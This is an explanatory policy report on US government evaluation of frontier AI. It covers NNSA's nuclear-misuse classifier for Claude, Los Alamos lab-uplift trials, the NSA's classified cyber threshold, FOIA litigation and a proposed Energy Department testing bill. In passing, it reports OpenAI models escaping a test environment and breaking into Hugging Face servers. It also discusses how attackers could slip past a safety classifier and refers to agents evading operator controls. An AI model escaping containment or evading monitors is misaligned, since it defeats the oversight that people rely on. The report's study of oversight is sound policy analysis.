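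The classifier missed 11 of about 220 harmful prompts, so its true miss rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Someone who returns several times is more likely to be flagged at least once. If each conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping, three in a row would escape about once in 7,000 times. A deliberate attacker would escape more often, because a disguise that worked once would probably work again. In August 2025, Anthropic also ran the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic, so it could not flag conversations in the rest.

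Some evidence comes from outside the synthetic test. Anthropic's red team, which did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, so this example cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

### Objections to the arrangement

The public cannot check the standard behind these figures. NNSA supplied the indicators and examples, Anthropic built both the classifier and the test from them, and NNSA then confirmed the labels. If the indicators leave out an important route to a weapon, the test will probably leave it out too, and the classifier can score well even if it misses that route. Anthropic responds that synthetic prompts let the partners check the classifier without exposing classified information or users' data. That is a good reason to keep the indicators secret,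 but a more independent check is still possible. A second team with clearances could write new prompts without seeing the classifier and publish only the number of prompts and the error rates.

In September 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected to secrecy elsewhere in federal testing. He argued that the public had a right to know how the government reviews frontier models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The case for secrecy is stronger for nuclear weapon designs, where the law restricts what anyone may publish.

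Government investigators can also publish results without publishing the dangerous material. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This finding is a reason to test a company's safeguards independently of the company, although attack planning is broader than weapon design and the finding does not measure the error rate of Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

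Testing commercial models for nuclear knowledge may be useful even though developers train them largely on public text, which should not contain Restricted Data, because someone can work out sensitive information from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. A model trained on much more text than any student has read might combine the same kind of material. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that national security required testing whether AI could generate such outputs. A would-be bomb maker would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply.

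NNSA's red teaming may have established how much nuclear knowledge Claude has, but readers cannot work this out from the published figures, which measure how well a classifier recognises worrying conversations. A company might want to know that a customer is trying to design a bomb even if its model could not help.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that the policy debate's focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is hypothetical and narrow, and that it has drawn attention away from the present use of AI in military surveillance and targeting. This matters in Anthropic's case because the company launched a partnership to make Claude available to American intelligence agencies a week before it disclosed the NNSA tests. Still, NNSA's specialists know about nuclear weapons, so stopping their tests would not produce better tests of targeting software.

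The partners have also not said what result would have kept the classifier out of service. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI used in defence and other safety-critical systems should meet established risk thresholds, and points out that American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing such risks. Anthropic wrote that its classifier "appears to strike the right balance", but without a limit set in advance, readers cannot tell whether missing one harmful prompt in twenty counts as success.

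Finally, Anthropic gains commercially from its association with NNSA. AI companies were already competing for government contracts when the tests became public. Anthropic later cited the classifier as one of its past projects with the Energy Department while seeking to expand its work there. The company argues in its defence that private developers lack the government's expertise and that its competitors can use the results too. It offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Sharing it would reduce Anthropic's technical advantage, but not the publicity it has already had. Customers could also easily mistake NNSA's agreement with the labels on a set of prompts for a much broader finding that Claude is safe.

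### Los Alamos and the biology laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for NNSA, has tested OpenAI's models in biology, where most of the expertise is not secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) and OpenAI (2024) announced the study in July 2024. In earlier written tests, GPT-4 had provided mild uplift in finding information that could help someone create a biological threat. The partners wanted to test whether a model could also help people carry out laboratory procedures. OpenAI pointed out that describing a laboratory technique is easier than performing it correctly on real samples.

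The researchers avoided dangerous organisms by choosing a harmless task that required similar skills. Participants had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. An instrument then checked for proinsulin, so success did not depend on an observer's opinion.

OpenAI had planned to test a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Volunteers in early trials found the video and audio distracting, and the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which worked through text.

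Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025). They randomly divided ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, but only one had ChatGPT. Only those who succeeded on one day went on to the next.

| Stage, first attempt | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
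|---|---|---|
| Day 1: insert the DNA and grow the bacteria | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Day 2: grow a colony and start production | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Day 3: prepare the sample for measurement | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Whole task | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The study was too small to establish the difference, although it looks large. Four of the ten people completed the task on their first attempt. If ChatGPT had no effect, at least three of those four would still have been in the ChatGPT group by chance about 26% of the time.

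Everyone who failed could try again, and experts helped participants who were stuck. Four of the five people with ChatGPT eventually succeeded. The paper reports three eventual successes in the other group but describes only two. Whichever count is right, a harder task might have shown a larger gap, and the researchers concluded that theirs was too easy to separate the groups well.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had already presented the work more confidently in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which states that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with such an improvement. They recommend that future studies record where people get stuck and how they use the model, rather than rely on comparing success rates.

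*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence from a larger trial of 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. The tasks together represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to AI models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures, although it was associated with a modest improvement in performance. Both trials used models that are now well behind the frontier, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect of late-2026 models.

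Biology suits this kind of test because a lack of practical skill often stops beginners, while the equipment and materials are widely available. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, where governments can control the fissile material. The Los Alamos team could publish its task, materials and measure of success, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment or criticize it. Outsiders cannot do this with a classified NNSA test.

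Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research funds, but it relied on OpenAI for the models and for advice on how they worked.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop in 2025 that other companies could easily adopt the nuclear classifier. As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have announced doing so. A competitor could use NNSA's indicators, but it would still have to fit a classifier to its own products and decide who reviews flagged conversations.

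In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories, and to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that the work includes reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review proposed uses and advise on AI safety. Their involvement could make it easier for the company and the laboratories to discuss sensitive results, but the agreement mainly concerns using models rather than testing them.

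Anthropic's work with NNSA did not protect it from a dispute with another part of the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to remove limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Agencies that already relied on the technology had six months to phase it out. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Trump's order affected the Energy Department, whose Idaho National Laboratory was trying out Claude for writing software.

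The administration's position was inconsistent. In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the designation still applied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company in May, so the order to stop using Claude evidently did not prevent every agency from testing it.

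It is unclear whether NNSA continued its own tests. In June 2026, Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum, including its instruction that the Energy Department develop rapid tests for nuclear risks. NNSA had begun working with Anthropic before that instruction and could continue without it, but only as long as both were willing.

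## The National Security Agency and the classified cyber threshold

NNSA can judge a model's nuclear answers because it keeps the country's nuclear weapons secrets. In cybersecurity, the US government has given a similar role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the networks that carry military and other classified information. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA's director decide when an AI model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other organisations get it.

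The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it knows hacking well but has its own uses for a model that excels at hacking.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 contains the testing scheme. Trump gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up, and told them to consult three other officials. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

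| Official | Part in building the scheme | Part in the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Secretary, through the NSA's director | Builder | The NSA's director decides |
| Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA's director | Builder | CISA's director advises |
| Treasury Secretary | Builder | None stated |
| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Adviser | The National Cyber Director advises |
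| President's assistant for science and technology | Adviser | Adviser |
| Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director | Adviser | None stated |

Under section 3(a), the builders must develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process that measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which a model is covered. They must share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its own model's result. CAISI, as part of NIST, can influence the benchmark's design, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST before making the determination.

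The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only chooses the threshold or also decides which models meet it. Read strictly, the sentence has the director choose the threshold, and section 3(b) leaves it to "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators think the director makes both decisions. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, reads it this way in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), as does Defense One in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

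Any such threshold requires choosing a cutoff and test conditions. Suppose the NSA told models to break into 40 simulated networks and set the cutoff at 20. A model that succeeded on 19 would be almost as dangerous as one that succeeded on 21, but only the second would be covered. The number of successes also depends on how many tries the testers allow. The government has not published any of these settings.

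Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and they can give the government access to a covered model, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that need better tools.

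The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 March could give it to a bank's security team on 31 March and release it to the public later. The order does not specify how long partners have access before the public does.

Section 3(c) bars the use of section 3 to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. This bar applies only to section 3, so agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws, including export controls. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer therefore could not rely on the order to have a judge enforce the 30-day limit or review the NSA's determination.

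Trump provided no new money for this work, so it relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report adds that the order does not make clear which organisations should build the benchmark or with what resources.

### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks calls the shorter period a "game changer" because companies can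 take part without delaying their releases.

That depends on when the model is ready. A company loses no time if the government can test the model during a final month that the company would have spent on its own safety tests anyway. Otherwise, the review delays the release. A company that releases a major model every three months would lose a third of that interval to a 30-day review and all of it to a 90-day one.

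The signed order also routes NIST's advice through the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft sought it directly from NIST's director. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the two versions otherwise much the same. He called the change a minor win for the technology industry, which still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### A framework for invited companies

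On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. It had shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sent comments. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. But a White House official declined to publish the framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

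Officials presented the framework to companies at a staff-level meeting the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

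Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art abilities, and present a national security risk. The person who described the briefing to her said the government had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions.

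Under the "state-of-the-art" condition, a model that qualifies today may stop qualifying once better ones appear, even though it remains just as useful to an attacker. If the government applies the condition strictly, a developer six months behind the leaders could release a model without review even if an equally capable one needed review six months earlier.

The government asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so that it would test something close to the product. A group of officials from different agencies would run the review. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If she is right, the rule would also reduce the risk from companies using unreleased models internally, a risk that many proposals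 for AI oversight ignore.

The White House told developers at the meeting that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

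Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This may make little difference in practice, because a Chinese company is unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and the NSA can download the model as soon as it is public.

The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, people will already have copies, so only a test before release can prevent the harm. Smaller developers are divided on whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

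### Participants and designations

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way but did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One cautions that "access" could mean several things, such as using a model through the company's own service, installing it on government computers, or receiving it for a security test.

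In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". Others may have taken part without the public knowing. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who participated. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model.

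In November the White House replaced Cairncross, who had carried out the order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. As National Cyber Director, Davies is one of the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The best evidence that the scheme is operating comes from a lawsuit over the government's refusal to describe it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records subject to nine exemptions. It sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. The defendants, which do not include the NSA, are the Office of the National Cyber Director,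 the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) requests the programme's rules, participants, criteria for trusted partners and legal authority, but not the secret benchmark or threshold to which the framework refers. The organisation argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies cannot find out why officials rejected them. It also argues that delay would make the records useless, because companies release new models every few weeks or months.

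The government replied on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and it withheld every page, despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In such cases the government normally supplies an index that describes each record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

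- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government's grounds include national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cited it as the record that covers the legal basis.
- The other 28 records are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September. They identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

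The messages indicate that officials had begun to treat at least one model as covered, but they do not show how many models or developers were involved. The first message predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were deciding who could use advanced models before they had finished the rules for those decisions.

The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, because the exemption protects information that officials have properly classified. If the document repeats part of the classified threshold, the government could black out those lines and release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that no part could be separated in this way. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question as of 6 November.

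The missing legal authority may be less serious than it seems. An agency needs little authority to accept a model that a company voluntarily offers. It needs more if it decides which private organisations may have the model, or if companies that refuse to take part can expect to face repercussions.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and Claude Fable 5 was a limited version for the public. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended both models worldwide, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality in that time. Protect Democracy says the government had never used this export-control authority to restrict access to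 an AI model. Officials first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

The government had evidence about the hacking ability of Anthropic's models. On 11 June, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official later gave a more modest account, which Finley reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours in a test Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

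No public document connects this test with the directive. There is also no sign that the NSA's director had formally designated either model, and the classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models, but its findings reportedly had little influence. The suspension may have resulted from what officials had learned about Mythos, but not from the process Trump had just ordered.

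The episode weakens the claim that participation is voluntary. Section 3 does not require any company to submit a model, but every American developer now knows that another agency can take its product off the market in an afternoon. Other developers soon worked more closely with the government. OpenAI did so before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Protect Democracy alleges that the company privately agreed to limit distribution to partners the government had vetted. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These companies may have had other reasons to cooperate, so the timing does not prove that they acted out of fear.

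However, cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which was already helping intelligence agencies test their networks when the directive arrived. A developer considering the voluntary review might reasonably ask whether taking part would make a sudden restriction less likely or only give officials more reasons to impose one. The dispute also disrupted government work, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

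### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows from its own operations how an intrusion works from beginning to end. After finding a flaw, an intruder must often still move through the network, avoid detection and reach something valuable. An agency that does this regularly can judge whether a model has solved the hard part or only a textbook exercise. The NSA also knows which methods foreign services use, and can build tests around them without revealing how it learned of them.

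The NSA can also compare test scores with performance on real networks, while most other testers have only simulations. It has used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. If a model scored well on the benchmark but failed on those networks, the NSA could correct the benchmark.

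Classifying a test keeps it out of developers' training data and avoids showing attackers which model to use. But these reasons apply more strongly to the tasks than to the results. In December 2026 UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had built its tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. In the announcement, AISI warned companies to improve their defences but did not give attackers a method.

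The NSA can also work in public. In October 2026 its AI security centre joined CAISI and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the 1980s the agency evaluated commercial computers against criteria it published.

### The case against it

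The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no expert outside the process can catch mistakes. If the benchmark relied on a type of attack that models happen to perform well, the NSA would designate too many models, and its own results would seem to confirm that they were dangerous. The officials whom the director must consult could object, but they all serve the same President and the director can overrule them.

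Another difficulty is that the NSA may want to use the ability it is measuring. Three days after the executive order, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies in NSPM-11 to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A low threshold would give the government more models a month early. During that month, the NSA could learn what a model can do against foreign networks before their defenders can prepare. It might also find flaws in common software and have to choose whether to report them for repair or keep them for espionage.

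The order mentions limits on how the government may use a submitted model, which could prevent this, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. But using a submitted model to prepare for lawful espionage could still be unfair to the company that offered it for a safety test.

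The NSA's two missions also conflict over encryption, which it tries to break abroad and protect at home. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA said discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other American officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. The public warning is some evidence that the NSA takes its protective mission seriously, but outsiders cannot tell whether it handles its classified findings in the same way.

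Developers have no way to contest a designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which studies technology policy, said in Breaking Defense that developers can decline the program but not the label. This is clearest for a model already on sale, because the NSA can test it as any customer could. The NSA cannot properly measure an unreleased closed model unless the developer provides it. The label imposes no duty by itself, but it could affect a company's customers and investors or lead to export controls.

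The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. It also expects foreign developers to hesitate before submitting their models to an American intelligence agency. A voluntary scheme can become an informal obligation once the largest companies join, because customers may start to treat a review as part of ordinary care.

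Smaller firms have a stronger complaint than the large developers. A company like OpenAI can comment on a draft and ask officials what they want, but a start-up that was not invited on 4 August cannot find out whether its next model might be covered, how to prepare for a review or how to become a trusted partner. The threshold may need to be secret, but that does not explain why a company cannot see the application procedure.

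The benchmark may also measure too little. It concerns only cyber capability, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not cause a model to be covered. The order also does not mention whether a model stays within its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators working on this problem cannot know whether the government's review tests for it.

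Some critics would take the work away from the NSA altogether. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead so that the public can question it. But a civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of attackers, and CAISI, the obvious candidate, stopped publishing its evaluations in June.

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a smaller change in October 2026. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as independent assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation's candidates include a centre at the non-profit MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving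 cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

FFRDCs have advantages over commercial auditors. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Their limits on outside work also keep them from depending on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. By contrast, six companies that signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House in September are to hire their own external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

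Their independence from the government is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that relies on the Defense Department for contracts has a reason not to embarrass the NSA, which is part of that department. The arrangement would work better if the assessor sent its findings to every official the NSA's director must consult and to the relevant committees of Congress, because a written disagreement would be harder to ignore.

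The proposal's supporters concede that an additional assessor would require time and money. The time would depend on the assessor's task. If it needed 14 days per model and worked within the 30-day window, the NSA would have only 16 days left for its own tests, unless both could use the model at once. If it worked before the window opened, the total would rise to 44 days, about half of what Trump rejected in May and about three times what some companies wanted. Each additional site that holds an unreleased model also gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service has warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

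An assessor could avoid most of this delay by examining the benchmark instead of every model. It could check once or twice a year whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the elicitation is good enough and whether the threshold makes sense. It would then retest an individual model only when the result was close to the threshold or the developer disputed it. This would catch errors in the benchmark and give developers a limited form of appeal.

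FFRDCs would not make the rules easier for outsiders to see. For that, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Such criteria may be needed because the government, according to its explanation in the index in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, derives the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. An organisation's chance of early access may therefore depend on whether it already buys from the right developer. A rural hospital or a small water company could meet published criteria without being an important customer.

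## The proposal for compulsory testing by the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before release or pay at least $1 million a day. Developers submit models voluntarily to the NSA's review, which Trump ordered eight months after the senators' proposal.

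### What the bill requires

Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Its main terms are as follows.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train |
| Who must take part | Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use |
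| What the department may request | Code, training data, weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training |
| Start of the programme | Within 90 days of enactment |
| Penalty | At least $1 million for each day of violation |
| Report to Congress | Within 360 days of enactment, with yearly updates |
| Expiry | After seven years, unless Congress renews the programme |

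The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of human control, use as a weapon by the country's enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The department's red teams would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations, in which the assessors usually do not know whose model they are testing.

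After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules, such as licensing and the automatic monitoring of AI hardware.

The proposal tells the department to develop options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It does not give the department the power to nationalise a technology it considers too risky, although Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) claims that it does.

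Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because companies face penalties for withholding information. That description is fair because no company could lawfully release a covered model without satisfying the department's requests.

The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit whose president welcomed it as a bipartisan attempt at oversight, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that the programme would help the government keep up with a rapidly changing technology.

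### One model's path through the bill

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the computation is six times the product of these numbers, or 6 × 10¹² × 2.5 × 10¹³ = 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would cover the model.

The developer could then have this model write training text for a smaller one with 200 billion parameters. Training the smaller model on the same number of tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold, but the smaller model might keep much of the larger one's ability. The bill does not specify whether the larger model's computation counts towards the smaller one's total. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it in a joint resolution, which the President could veto.

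The developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start the training run, but the bill does not explicitly require the developer to notify the department. The department might treat registration as part of the duty to "participate in the program", but the bill does not define participation.

Next, the department asks for the weights. It may request whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", but the bill does not specify who decides what is necessary, how long the developer has to reply, or how securely the department must store the material. It is also unclear from the text whether the developer could comply by letting testers use the model on the developer's own computers instead.

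The tests have no deadline or pass mark, and some of the definitions are too broad to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system acts against its instructions, so a model that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200 would count. Damage to labour markets could be hard to test for because it might appear only after millions of people had used the model.

If the testers find that the model can help a beginner attack a power station, the department must describe the risk in its report, but it has no explicit power to stop the release. The bill bans deployment by a developer that has not taken part in the testing or has not supplied the requested material. A developer that had done both could argue that it may release the model despite a bad result, and perhaps before the tests are over. The department could answer that taking part includes waiting for the tests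 to finish. On that reading, a slow test could block a release indefinitely, and the bill contains no appeal procedure.

Suppose the developer refuses on 1 March to hand over the weights and releases the model on 1 April. By the end of April, the developer will have broken the duty to supply material for 61 days and the ban on deployment for 30. The minimum fine is $61 million if the government counts each day once, or $91 million if it counts the two violations separately. The bill does not specify which method applies, who imposes the fine, or whether there is a maximum. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would be less than 2% of its daily revenue. It might prefer to pay the fine rather than delay an important product.

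The bill has a serious gap because it defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the developer's own staff could use the model throughout. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal argued for their bill in September 2026 by citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and a ban on deployment would not have prevented that. Tests during development might have revealed the danger, but the bill does not require the department to test a model at that stage.

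### Why the Energy Department?

The senators did not explain in the bill why they chose the department, but it has several things needed to test models for dangerous abilities. It oversees 17 national laboratories, and two of its supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, are among the fastest in the world, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. With enough computing power of its own, the department could run a large model thousands of times without sending secret questions to a company's servers. The department's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes a similar arrangement, in which weapons scientists use frontier models on the classified Venado system at Los Alamos.

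The laboratories can also check answers that other testers cannot. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that the laboratories' computers can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at a scale unmatched elsewhere. If a model proposed a change to a weapon design, a cleared scientist could simulate it rather than rely on an expert's opinion. NNSA has already tested Claude for nuclear knowledge.

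This expertise covers only part of what the bill would have the department test. Physicists have no special knowledge of how a chatbot affects competition or civil liberties, and the department has little experience deciding when a company may sell software. Most laboratory staff work on science, energy and weapons rather than testing AI.

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme and no new money for it. By contrast, the Department of Energy AI Act, which senators proposed in 2024 but Congress did not pass, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Testing would have received only part of that money, because the bill covered the development of AI as well as the evaluation of its risks.

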